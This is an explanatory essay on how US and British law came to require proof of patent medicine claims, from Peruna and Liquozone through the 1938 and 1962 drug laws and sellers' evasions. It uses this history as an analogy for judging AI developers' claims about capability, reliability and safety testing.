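# Verifying AI developers' capability and safety claims, with lessons from patent medicine regulation

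## What were patent medicines, and why could buyers not judge the claims?

Patent medicines were branded remedies, usually with secret formulas, that manufacturers sold directly to the public. They were big business in the United States from the early 1800s until the Second World War, and their sellers promised to cure almost anything, including cancer and tuberculosis. Over the twentieth century, legislators, regulators and courts gradually required sellers of health products to have evidence for their claims. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make public claims about what their systems can do, how often they go wrong and how the companies tested them for danger. Buyers have trouble checking many of these claims too, and some of the claims are now being disputed in court.

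### The trade around 1905

Hardly any patent medicines had a patent. According to American Heritage's *Sweet Extract Of Hokum*, a popular history of the trade, patent applicants had to reveal their ingredients, and after seventeen years anyone could copy the medicine. A trademark required no disclosure and could be kept forever, and its owner could change the medicine's ingredients at any time.

Troesken (2010) calculated in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* that real spending per person on patent medicines grew 114-fold between 1810 and 1939, while GDP per person grew fivefold. By 1909 the industry ranked 38th of the 259 industries in the US manufacturing census, in the same range as paint and agricultural implements.

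Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated in *The Great American Fraud* (1905), a series for Collier's Weekly, that Americans would spend some 75 million dollars on patent medicines that year. Adams was a campaigning journalist, but his figure is plausible. With about 84 million Americans, it comes to roughly 90 cents each, or a little over 20 dollars in 2009 money, which falls between Troesken's figures of $12.69 for 1889 and $26.07 for 1919.

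Makers put a good part of that money back into newspaper advertising. F. J. Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure, printed a clause in red on his advertising contracts that voided them if hostile legislation passed, such as a law requiring makers to publish their formulas. He told a meeting of fellow manufacturers that when a bill in Illinois threatened him, he wrote to about forty papers reminding them of the clause, and every one ran an article the next week. Other large firms copied the clause. Newspapers therefore stood to lose money if they warned readers about useless remedies.

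Adams found alcohol in tonics, opiates in soothing syrups for babies, cocaine in catarrh powders, and acetanilid, a drug that depresses the heart, in headache powders. He listed more than twenty deaths that newspapers had reported after people took acetanilid remedies. The most common fault, though, was that the medicines did nothing. Troesken cites a review by a Professor Richter of chemical analyses of 938 secret remedies, in which 52 percent had only harmless or inert ingredients and 22 percent had violent or poisonous ones.

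### Peruna

Adams called Peruna the most prominent remedy in the country. Samuel B. Hartman of Columbus, Ohio, once a physician in good standing, sold it for a dollar a bottle as a cure for catarrh, an old word for an inflamed and running nose or throat. Hartman used the word more broadly in his book *The Ills of Life*, where he described pneumonia as catarrh of the lungs, dyspepsia as catarrh of the stomach and appendicitis as catarrh of the appendix. A reader with almost any complaint could conclude that he had catarrh and needed Peruna.

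Peruna's maker confirmed to Adams that the formula was seven drugs in cologne spirits, the trade term for alcohol. The drugs made up less than half of one percent of the product, too little to have any effect. The rest was about three parts water to one part nearly pure alcohol, or roughly 24 percent alcohol. Adams compared a bottle of Peruna to five bottles of beer of the same size. A former agent said it cost 15 to 18 cents to make, including the bottle and wrapper.

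Some buyers knew they were buying alcohol, especially in places where they could not buy liquor, but others were temperance supporters who did not know. In August 1905 the federal Office of Indian Affairs banned licensed traders from selling Peruna to Native Americans because it was too effective as an intoxicant. When the Treasury ruled that Peruna must have a detectable medicinal effect or be taxed as a drink, Hartman added a powerful laxative, according to American Heritage, and kept selling it under the same name.

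Peruna's specialty was endorsements from public figures. The company advertised letters from fifty members of Congress and quoted thirty-six of them. Adams found that twenty-one of the thirty-six contained no indication that the writer had ever tasted Peruna. One congressman wrote, probably as a joke, that after a single bottle his secretary seemed "like a different man". Hartman told Adams more than once that no drug cures disease, with the possible exception of quinine for malaria. He thought Peruna worked through the patient's belief in it, helped by mild stimulation. So he did not believe his own advertising in the sense a sick person would take it.

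### Why the market did not correct itself

Adams argued that useless medicines could keep their customers because most sick people get better anyway. Someone who took Peruna for a cold on Tuesday and felt well on Friday could not know how he would have felt without it.

Psychologists write the missing comparison as a subtraction. In the form that Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, use for it, the effect of a remedy is

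Δp = P(recovery with the remedy) − P(recovery without it)

Suppose that 80 colds in 100 clear up within a week whether or not the patient takes anything. Then Δp is 0.8 − 0.8, or zero, and the remedy is worthless. But a buyer who takes it for every cold sees it "work" four times out of five. Laboratory participants make this mistake even when they can see both rates. Chow and colleagues describe many experiments in which people judge a button or drug that has no effect. The more often the good outcome happens, the more people credit the button or drug. Outside the laboratory, people may not know the recovery rate without treatment at all. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* points out that people who almost always use a treatment learn too little about how they would do without it.

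Getting that second number takes a controlled test, which customers could not run on themselves. Adams's magazine, Collier's, paid for one on Liquozone, a best-selling germ killer that was nearly 99 percent water, with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid. Its makers recommended it for dozens of diseases, including cancer. Collier's waited more than four months for them to prove that it killed germs inside the body, and got mostly testimonials and generalities. It then hired Lederle Laboratories in New York, which infected 24 guinea pigs with anthrax and let Liquozone's representative choose twelve for treatment. All 24 died within a day. In a diphtheria test, all six treated animals died, while two of the three untreated ones survived. These numbers are too small to prove Adams's suggestion that Liquozone did harm, but the company's representative accepted that the tests were fair and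 that Liquozone was useless as an internal germicide.

Customers also could not learn much from each other. Testimonials came from people who recovered and not from people who died, so even an honest collection gave a false picture. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) measured the same distortion in Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book. Among reviewers about six months into the diet, 93 percent reported losing 10 kilograms or more, while 27 percent of participants in a clinical trial of the diet lost that much. Fake reviews might explain some of the gap, but the distortion was of similar size in every period from 1996 to 2012, which fits disappointed dieters not posting reviews better than it fits a marketing campaign. Patent medicine makers could also edit the letters. A Georgia doctor wrote that Liquozone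 had been ineffective when he took it himself, and Adams saw the original letter with that part struck out in blue pencil.

Economists call products such as cold remedies *credence goods*, because the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to search goods and experience goods. The buyer can inspect a *search good* before paying, and can judge an *experience good* after using it. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Car repair is the usual example of a credence good, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it really needed the new part.

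Troesken has a rather different explanation, in which buyers see the failures and keep buying. In his model the buyer's estimate of the chance that the next medicine will work is

π = 1 / (κ + f)

where κ stands for the buyer's medical knowledge (1 is complete ignorance) and f is the number of failures he has seen. The most he will pay is π times the value of a cure. If a cure is worth $500 to him and κ is 1, he will pay up to $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. After 3,000 failures he will still pay about 17 cents. The price he will accept keeps falling but never reaches zero, so a cheap enough bottle always finds a buyer. And since nobody is ever cured, nobody leaves the market, and each year's newly sick join those who are still searching. An honest doctor does badly in this market because he tells the patient that the disease is incurable.

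The two accounts probably fit different illnesses. A buyer with a cold gets better on his own and credits the medicine. A buyer with kidney disease or cancer sees the medicine fail but tries another brand, because he is desperate and the next bottle costs a dollar. In both cases, accurate information did little to stop people buying. Adams describes a cut-rate Chicago drug store that put up a window sign calling patent medicines worthless and had its salesmen tell customers the same. Patent medicines still made up a third of its business.

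### Claims, substantiation and the burden of proof

A *claim* is a statement, express or implied, that a buyer would take as a fact about a product or a company. Implied claims matter as much as express ones. After public criticism, Liquozone's makers issued new advertising that never said the product cured anything, but a sick reader would have taken it as a promise of a cure. It had "I'm well because of Liquozone" in huge type, followed by a list of diseases "where it applies".

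*Substantiation* is the evidence a seller holds to support a claim. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is missing. In 1905 this burden fell on critics in practice. Collier's had to pay for guinea pigs to show that Liquozone didn't work, while its makers could keep selling it without proof. Much of the later law moved the burden onto the seller.

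### What AI developers claim, and what a user can check

Buyers of chatbots and buyers of the patent medicine Peruna have similar difficulty judging some kinds of claims, even if the two products differ as things to regulate.

A *capability* claim, such as "our model can write a working computer program from a description in ordinary English", is about what a system can do. A user can check this one fairly well by asking for a program and running it. But developers often state capability as a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks used to test and compare AI models. The score is harder to judge because a user doesn't know whether the tasks resemble their own work, or which other scores the developer left out.

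A *reliability* claim is about how often a system gets things right in ordinary use, for example "our assistant answers nine medical questions in ten correctly". Users can easily see a system's price and speed, but they cannot work out how often it is wrong from a handful of conversations. They may catch a particular mistake, but they will miss many others. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of a fluent answer with invented citations and a program that fails only in rare cases.

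Zhang and colleagues modeled two competing firms. In their model, a more reliable AI system gives each user an extra benefit v but is slower, which lowers its value to them by ℓ. Only a fraction λ of users can understand a truthful certificate of its reliability, so on average users value the better system at λv − ℓ more than its rival. If v is 10, ℓ is 3 and one user in five understands the certificate, the better system appears to be worth 1 less than its rival (0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1), although it is really worth 7 more. In some conditions both firms sell the unreliable version, even though users would be better off overall if one of them sold the reliable one. The result is theoretical, with no market data behind it, but it shows that users can end up worse off even when no firm lies.

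*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants worked through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could hand the decision to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even participants with full information handed over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. Participants also found out afterwards how good their chosen system was, which real users of a medical or legal chatbot often don't.

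A *safety-testing* claim is a developer's public statement about what safety tests it ran, how it ran them or what they showed, such as "before release we tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it gave no meaningful help". An ordinary user cannot check such a claim. He might learn something about the model by trying to make it misbehave, but nothing about what the company did before release.

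A buyer can read the developer's documents. A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A careful reader can compare the two to see whether the tests in the system card match the promises in the framework. But the developer wrote both, so a reader who wants to know whether the tests happened as described has to trust the developer or find someone who was allowed to look.

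## How did US law come to demand proof of health claims?

Until 1906, no federal law covered what a medicine maker printed on the bottle. In 1906, 1912, 1938 and 1962, Congress changed the rules on who had to prove what about a medicine, and when. Sellers had to prove nothing in 1905, but after 1962 the maker of a new drug had to prove that it worked before selling it.

### The 1906 Act and the cancer cure

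The Food and Drugs Act of June 30, 1906, made it an offense to ship adulterated or misbranded food and drugs from one state to another. A drug was misbranded if its package or label carried a statement about it that was "false or misleading in any particular". The label also had to state how much alcohol, opium, cocaine, acetanilid and a few other drugs the package contained, but the maker did not have to list anything else. Nobody had to test a medicine or show it to an official before selling it, and the Act did not cover newspaper advertising.

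The 1906 Act required labels to be honest about a product's contents, so a dangerous product could be legal if its label was accurate. Radithor was a radium drink that its maker sold as a treatment for impotence and dozens of diseases. It killed a well-known businessman, Eben Byers, by radium poisoning. It was legal because the label correctly called it radioactive water, according to *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now enforces the drug laws.

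Officials at first assumed that a false promise of a cure was also misbranding, but Johnson, a seller in Missouri, contested this. The labels on Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer said "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", although no official had guaranteed anything. The government charged that the products were worthless and that Johnson knew it. The trial judge dismissed the indictment, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *United States v. Johnson* (1911), even though the majority took it as given that the labels were false or at least misleading.

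Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, argued mostly from the wording of the Act, which banned false statements about "such article, or the ingredients or substances contained therein". He wrote that in ordinary English a false statement about ingredients is a false statement of what they are, and he read the words about the article as a whole the same way. On this reading, a label was illegal only if it misled buyers about what was in the bottle, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. The other offenses in the same section, such as imitating another product or concealing the alcohol, were also about identity. The Act also punished honest mistakes. Holmes thought it natural to hold shippers responsible for errors about their own ingredients, but unlikely that Congress meant to punish "mistaken praise". Congress had also left the question of misbranding to the Bureau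 of Chemistry, whose staff could analyze a medicine's ingredients but were not an obvious choice to judge whether it cured cancer.

Holmes also doubted that Congress would want to set standards in "regions where opinions are far apart". He cited a 1902 case in which the Court had stopped the Postmaster General from blocking a magnetic healing school's mail. The Ninth Circuit's *Research Laboratories v. United States* (1948) quotes the 1902 Court's reasoning that people differ about the effectiveness of almost any treatment, and that the Post Office could not call a disputed opinion fraud.

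Charles Evans Hughes dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that the Senate had passed a narrow version of the clause, covering only statements about "constituent ingredients", and that Congress later widened it to cover the article itself. He also cited nearly thirty cases over cure claims in which sellers had pleaded guilty or had not contested the seizure of their goods. One was the maker of Gowan's Pneumonia Cure, whose label promised a "food for the lungs". Hughes accepted that courts should acquit whenever a claim was a matter of opinion. But he considered some cure claims "downright falsehoods", and would have allowed a conviction if the government could show that the remedy was absolutely worthless.

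Hughes probably had the better argument about what Congress intended in 1906, given how the wording changed. But Holmes had raised a real difficulty, because the law had not settled who should decide which medical claims were false or what evidence they should use.

### "False and fraudulent"

Congress responded within fifteen months with the Sherley Amendment of August 23, 1912, which added cure claims to the definition of misbranding, but only if they were "false and fraudulent". Its sponsor, Representative Swagar Sherley of Kentucky, told the House that his bill would catch plain cheats "without undertaking to have the government enter into the disputed domain" of medical opinion. *Kar-Ru Chemical Co. v. United States*, a later case about another remedy, quotes the speech. Sherley said he was following the dissenters, but Hughes's dissent would have required only proof that the medicine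 was worthless. The amendment also required the government to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

The makers of Eckman's Alterative, a two-dollar bottle that was 12 percent alcohol by weight, challenged the amendment as unconstitutional. Their circular said, "We know it has cured and that it has and will cure Tuberculosis." The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States of America* (1916), and this time Hughes wrote for the Court. The company argued that the law punished people for their views on medicine. Hughes answered that a seller's state of mind is itself a fact, and that people who make a medicine usually know more about it than buyers do, so the law can hold them to good faith. But the ruling also meant that the government had to establish that the seller had put the statement in the package "with actual intent to deceive".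 A court could infer this intent from the circumstances, but it could not rule against the seller without finding it.

The resulting law protected sincere quacks. Janssen, the FDA's historian, wrote in *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (1981) that a defendant had only to show that he personally believed in his remedy. Samuel Hartman, the maker of Peruna, would have been unusually easy to convict because he told a reporter that no drug cures disease. A maker who had never tested his product was much safer, since there were no results to show that he knew his claims were false.

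Banbar was an extract of the horsetail weed, sold as a treatment for diabetes when insulin was already available. The government presented evidence that Banbar had no effect and disproved the maker's evidence that it did, but still lost the case because it had not shown that the maker meant to cheat anyone. The law professor David Cavers, who helped draft the reform bill of 1933, pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die as surely as if the weed were a poison.

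Secret formulas made the government's job even harder. In *United States v. Tuberclecide Co* (S.D. Cal. 1916), a government chemist had used up almost a whole bottle of a tuberculosis remedy to find out what was in it. The medicine's inventor then testified that it contained at least four more ingredients, and the judge remarked that the government had offered no proof that he was lying.

The B. & M. case shows that much of the legal argument could be about paperwork. Young's *The Medical Messiahs* (1967), a history of twentieth-century quackery, lists B. & M., a liniment, among the remedies that outlived the 1906 Act. The F. E. Rollins Company of Boston packed each bottle with a 32-page booklet that recommended rubbing on or inhaling the liniment for tuberculosis, influenza and pleurisy. The government seized a shipment in Baltimore and brought three charges, which the company challenged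 before trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (*United States v. 17 Bottles, Etc*, 1932).

The government alleged that B. & M., a liniment, was adulterated because its booklet called it antiseptic and it was not. The judge struck this out, since "antiseptic" did not promise any particular strength. He also struck out the charge that parts of the booklet were false or misleading, because the rule against such statements covered only what a package or label "shall bear", and the booklet was loose inside the carton. That left the charge about curing disease. The 1912 amendment covered booklets, but only if their claims were fraudulent. The government accused the company of making its claims either knowing they were false or in reckless disregard of the truth, and the company objected that recklessness fell short of intent to deceive. More than 25 years after Congress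 passed the Act, the lawyers were still arguing over these points and had not reached the question of whether the liniment could treat tuberculosis.

The FDA did win cases under this law. Between 1917 and 1934 it took action 23 times against Pabst's Okay Specific, a 60-proof remedy that promised to cure gonorrhea "positively and without fail". Cavers's description of the procedure helps explain how a seller could lose so often and stay in business. The FDA went to court to seize particular goods, and the court condemned them unless someone appeared to defend them. A maker could give up one shipment and send another. The government had to prove fraud only if the maker contested the seizure.

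### Advertising and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress had set up in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, was responsible for newspaper and radio advertising. It ordered the Raladam Company to stop advertising Marmola as a safe treatment for obesity. Marmola was made from dried thyroid and could cause a racing heart and insomnia. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931) the Supreme Court set the order aside. It held that the Commission could act against false advertising only if it proved injury to competition, not just harm to customers. This was an odd requirement for the patent medicine trade, because a rival that lost sales to Marmola might well be selling something just as bad.

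The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was weak even where it could act. As Cavers explained, the worst a false advertiser faced was an order to stop, followed by a court order to stop if he disobeyed. The reform bill would therefore have given the FDA control of food and drug advertising. Patent medicine makers preferred the FTC, which lobbied hard to keep the work. Its supporters won in March 1938, when the Wheeler-Lea Act left that advertising under the FTC.

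The Wheeler-Lea Act banned "unfair or deceptive" practices in general, so the Commission no longer had to show that a competitor had been injured, as *Raladam* had required. The Act set a civil penalty for violating a final order and let the Commission ask a court to halt a food, drug or cosmetic advertisement while a case was pending. A false advertisement became a crime only if the product could injure health or the advertiser intended to defraud. Some members of the House wanted civil penalties of up to $3,000 for any false advertisement for these products, and up to $5,000 if the product was harmful. Representative Clarence Lea opposed them after talking to the FTC, telling the House, "This is not the practical way to deal with business men."

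Cavers was on the losing side of this fight and admitted he was biased. But he cites testimony by FTC Commissioner Ewin Davis that *Raladam* was an extreme case and applied in very few instances, so the ruling can't explain most of the Commission's poor record. Even after 1938, the Commission still had to prove that an advertisement was false. The rule that advertisers must have evidence before they make a claim came only in the 1970s.

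### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

Congress took five years and one day to pass the bill that replaced the 1906 Act. To win public support, the FDA assembled an exhibit of about 100 dangerous or worthless products that it lacked the power to remove, and a reporter called it the Chamber of Horrors. Most Americans heard little about the bill. Cavers found that the New York Times had put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed publishers' fear of losing advertising revenue, which F. J. Cheney had exploited with his red clause a generation earlier.

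Much of the fighting was over procedure. Under the old law the FDA could seize a product in many places at once, and a maker who wanted to defend it had to go to court in each place. In 1935 the Proprietary Association, which represented the leading patent medicine makers, got the Senate to allow only one seizure at a time in most misbranding cases. Cavers worried that in the next influenza epidemic useless remedies would flood the market, and the FDA could make only one seizure of each until it won in court, months after the epidemic had passed. Later versions of the bill loosened the limit a little.

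Apple growers fought over a different kind of proof. Insecticide left traces of lead and arsenic on fruit, and the FDA had to convince a jury each time that such small amounts were dangerous. The bill let the Secretary of Agriculture set a legally binding limit in advance, so the government would only have to prove in court that the apples exceeded it.

The bill was still in committee in the fall of 1937 when people began to die from a new medicine. The S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections, as a liquid. Its pharmacist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and checked the mixture for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Animal tests or a look at the published literature would have revealed the danger. Cavers, writing a year later, put the death toll at 73 or more, perhaps over 90, while Janssen put it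 at more than 100.

The FDA set out to find all 240 gallons of Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide and recovered nearly everything that people had not already drunk. It could legally seize the drug because it was misbranded. An "elixir" is a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case for seizing it.

Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even under the reform bill as it then stood. The bill would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug, but only once it was on sale. So Congress added a provision that barred anyone from selling a new drug across state lines until the maker had submitted evidence that it was safe for the use on its label. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, the application normally took effect automatically. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act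 on June 25, 1938.

This was the first time that American law required drug makers in general to produce evidence before a sale, but the evidence only had to cover safety. For cure claims on a label, the government still had to show, after the product went on sale, that the claim was false or misleading, though it no longer had to prove fraud. In 1939, Banbar's maker could not have escaped liability by sincerely believing the product's claims. But a claim that nobody had tested was still fairly safe from legal action, because the government could not easily prove it false.

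### The 1962 amendments

The next change also followed a drug disaster, this time mostly abroad. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1938 law worked fairly well in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the drug's application because she was not satisfied with the evidence of safety. But the scandal gave Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating drug prices and advertising, the votes to pass a wider law.

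The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required the maker to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA now had to approve the drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. The maker had to supply "substantial evidence", which the statute defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. Such experts had to be able to conclude fairly from this evidence that the drug did what its label claimed.

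The word "controlled" was important because it required a comparison. A controlled trial gives the drug to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to others. Buyers of Peruna never had such a comparison, and a doctor's impression that his patients were improving cannot provide one.

Suppose a company has an arthritis tonic that nobody has ever properly tested. In 1911 it could print "cures arthritis" on the label even if the claim was false. In 1916 it could still do so if its owner believed the claim. In 1939 the tonic had to pass a safety review if it was new, but to stop the claim the government had to prove that the tonic didn't work. In 1963 the company could not sell it as a new drug at all without evidence that it worked. The tonic was equally untested in every year, but by 1963 the lack of evidence counted against the company instead of the government.

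Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, call the modern arrangement "approval regulation," in which the state requires a minimum set of experiments and can refuse the product based on the results. They argue that these two powers support a worldwide system of drug trials, because a company can't earn anything from a new drug until it has run them.

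### Drugs that were already on sale

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences for help in April 1966, according to the Academy, and panels of outside experts began the Drug Efficacy Study. They evaluated more than 3,400 drugs, according to the FDA's page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Their findings applied to more than 80 percent of the drugs then on the market.

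The panels graded each claim on a scale that included "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective". Another grade, "ineffective as a fixed combination", was for mixtures whose ingredients gave patients no added benefit when taken together. Their 1969 report described both the evidence for effectiveness and the labeling as poor in quality. These were mostly drugs from established companies that doctors prescribed every day. Three decades of premarket safety review had done little to make manufacturers find out whether their drugs worked.

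Removing a drug took longer than grading it. In September 1969 the FDA withdrew its approval from seven combination antibiotics made by Upjohn and refused the company a hearing. Upjohn went to court, where it could point to years of strong sales and wide acceptance by doctors. The appeals court ruled against Upjohn in 1970, holding that commercial success and acceptance by the profession were not, by themselves, substantial evidence. In 1905, sales and endorsements were the only evidence most sellers had.

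The FDA still had a few of the review's proceedings open in August 2022, and its policy was to let those drugs stay on the market in the meantime. Drugs sold without a prescription went through a separate review with a similar weakness. In *The Reason for the Sneezing*, Hall (2025) argues that nobody has had an incentive to run the studies that would prove old over-the-counter drugs ineffective. Hall's main example is phenylephrine, a decongestant that works as a nasal spray. FDA advisers concluded only in 2023 that it does not work when swallowed in the usual cold pills. Old drugs can stay on sale for decades without the good evidence a company needs to sell a new one.

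The table sets out the steps.

| Step | Who had to prove what | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act, after *Johnson* (1911) | Government: the label was false about the contents. Cure claims were not covered. | After sale |
| Sherley Amendment (1912), after *Seven Cases* (1916) | Government: the cure claim was false and the seller intended to deceive. | After sale |
| FTC Act, after *Raladam* (1931) | FTC: the advertising was deceptive and injured competition. | After the advertisement ran |
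| Wheeler-Lea Act (1938) | FTC: the advertising was deceptive. | After the advertisement ran |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | Maker: a new drug was safe. Government: a cure claim on the label was false or misleading. | Safety before sale, cure claims after |
| 1962 amendments | Maker: a new drug was safe and did what the label claimed. | Before sale |

### Britain

Britain had similar remedies and a similar exposé, but it moved more slowly. The British Medical Association's *Secret Remedies: What They Cost and What They Contain* (1909) published chemical analyses of popular medicines, including ones sold as cures for colds, consumption, kidney disease and diabetes. A parliamentary committee then took evidence for two years and reported in August 1914 that the law was practically powerless to stop anyone from advertising almost any preparation as a cure for almost any disease. The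 First World War began the same week, and Parliament shelved the report.

Parliament then restricted advertising disease by disease. It banned advertisements to the public for treatments of venereal disease in 1917 and of cancer in 1939. In 1941 it added diabetes, epilepsy, tuberculosis and several others, and required makers to disclose what their medicines contained. These bans avoided the problem that defeated the American government over Banbar, because a prosecutor under the Cancer Act had to show only that the seller had advertised the remedy, not that it was useless or that the seller knew it. But the bans also stopped true claims along with false ones. Britain did not require makers to show that a medicine was safe and effective before sale until the Medicines Act of 1968, which, like the American law of 1962, followed thalidomide.

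## How did sellers get round each rule?

American medicine sellers lost some freedom with each new law, but many kept selling much the same products with much the same promises. Usually they worked out exactly what a rule covered, then reworded the promise or made it somewhere the rule didn't apply. Some used their advertising money to stop rules from passing, and one company kept a case going for sixteen years.

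### From the label to the newspaper

The 1906 Act did not cover newspaper advertising, so a maker could tone down the label and leave the advertisement unchanged. This had little effect on sales, because the medicine sold mainly through its advertising. Buyers saw the advertisement before they went to the store, and probably read the label only after they got home, if they read it at all.

The federal government charged the Lydia E. Pinkham Medicine Company with misbranding its Vegetable Compound, which it sold for women's complaints. The company did not contest the charge and was fined $50, according to the FDA's *Misbranding of "Lydia E. Pinckhams Vegetable Compound"*. The man who had handled Pinkham's advertising for many years told Collier's in 1905 that the company spent $100,000 a month on advertising. At that rate, the fine equaled about 22 minutes of advertising. A later magazine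 advertisement included a disclaimer that the compound was no cure-all, followed by claims that three generations of women had tested and approved it and that a million had written in to say it had helped them.

The FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* records that seizures of misbranded and adulterated drugs increased in the 1920s and 1930s. But sellers kept attracting customers for the next shipment through newspaper advertisements. The seller of B. & M. liniment used the same tactic inside the carton, with a loose booklet that the ordinary rule against misleading labels did not cover.

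### Compliance as endorsement

The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* made druggists liable for selling misbranded goods across state lines, but a druggist who stocked hundreds of brands could not test them all. Section 9 therefore protected him from prosecution if he could produce a signed guaranty from the manufacturer or wholesaler that the goods complied with the Act. The government would prosecute the signer instead. To avoid writing a new guaranty for every sale, a manufacturer could file a general one with the Department of Agriculture, which gave the manufacturer a serial number to print on its packages. No official examined the product at any point.

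"Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act" meant that the manufacturer, not the druggist, would be liable if the product broke the law, but a shopper could easily think the government had guaranteed the medicine. *A Brief History of Drug Advertising and Regulation*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, reproduces an advertisement that used the phrase to sell Dr. J. O. Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar. Food companies did the same. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center has a label from a can of peas with a seal of purity and a guarantee that the peas met federal requirements.

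*Coca-Cola Guaranteed Under What?* (Munsey, 2004) describes a 1907 magazine advertisement in which Coca-Cola printed the phrase with the serial number 33324. The serial number did not prevent the government from accusing the company two years later of adulterating and misbranding the same drink. Federal agents impounded barrels and kegs of its syrup on the way to Chattanooga. The case lasted nine years and ended in a settlement, and the company changed how it made the syrup.

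The cancer remedies in the Johnson case are a worse example. Judge Philips, who dismissed the indictment at trial, quoted their labels. The Blood Purifier's label had the guaranty phrase and Serial No. 18131, followed by a promise of "splendid results in the treatment of cancer". The Cancerine Tablets' label began with "Complies with the Food and Drug Act, June 30, 1906." The government challenged the cure claims but not the compliance statements. The Supreme Court then decided that false cure claims did not break the Act, so the tablets' compliance statement was true as far as the cure claims went.

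The government had issued the serial numbers itself, and they were still on Johnson's bottles when it prosecuted him, so Munsey can't be quite right that it stopped such advertising as soon as it found out. In 1914 the departments that wrote the regulations under the Act abolished the printed phrase, reasoning that it led the public to believe the government had examined and approved the goods. Manufacturers got extra time to use up their old labels. Dealers could still get a guaranty, but on the invoice, where shoppers would not see it.

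### Testimonials and "matters of opinion"

The Post Office's power to stop mail fraud seemed well suited to mail-order cures. If the Postmaster General was satisfied that someone was using the mail to get money through false or fraudulent promises, he could have letters addressed to that person returned to their senders stamped "fraudulent." In May 1900 he issued such an order against the American School of Magnetic Healing in Nevada, Missouri, which treated patients by letter on the theory that the mind largely causes illness and can largely cure it. By its own account, the school had been receiving about 3,000 letters and between $1,000 and $1,600 a day. About 25,000 letters had piled up at the post office by the time it sued the local postmaster.

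The school won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), which Holmes cited nine years later in the Johnson case. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that the fraud statutes did not cover "mere matters of opinion", and that healing claims had "no exact standard of absolute truth" for proving them false. He compared magnetic healing with electrical treatment, homeopathy and smallpox vaccination. Each had believers and doubters, and Peckham did not think Congress had meant the Postmaster General to choose between them. He noted that people recover under every school of medicine, and that nobody could state as a fact that the treatment was the cause.

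Peckham had noticed how hard it was to tell whether a treatment worked, which also made Peruna's satisfied customers poor evidence, but he counted this in the school's favor. If no one could say whether the treatment worked, the government could not prove that the school was lying, and the school could go on promising cures. He took the argument as far as putting vaccination on the list, although by 1902 doctors had been comparing smallpox deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people for decades, and vaccination was far less uncertain than magnetic healing.

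The decision was narrower than sellers would have liked. The government had asked for the case to be dismissed before trial, so the Court had to accept the school's own description of its business. Peckham expressly left the government free to prove at trial that the school's actual business was a fraud. Two justices would have ruled against the school without a trial. The Post Office could still win cases where it had evidence that a seller was dishonest. Adams quotes one of its reports, which found that an advertiser knew he was deceiving people and sent every customer the same remedy without asking about the illness. But Adams adds that, apart from cures for "weak manhood", the department had done nothing about patent medicines and did not plan to.

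If a cure was a matter of opinion, the safest way for a company to advertise one was to print a customer's letter. Readers could draw their own conclusions, and the company promised nothing itself. Some companies also sought out testimonials. An agent for Paine's Celery Compound offered a Chicago newspaper a full-page advertisement, with blank spaces in the middle, if the paper could supply strong testimonials from local politicians. The paper's reporters got them. Several of the politicians later admitted that they had never tasted the compound and had signed because they liked to appear in print as prominent citizens.

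### Paying for silence

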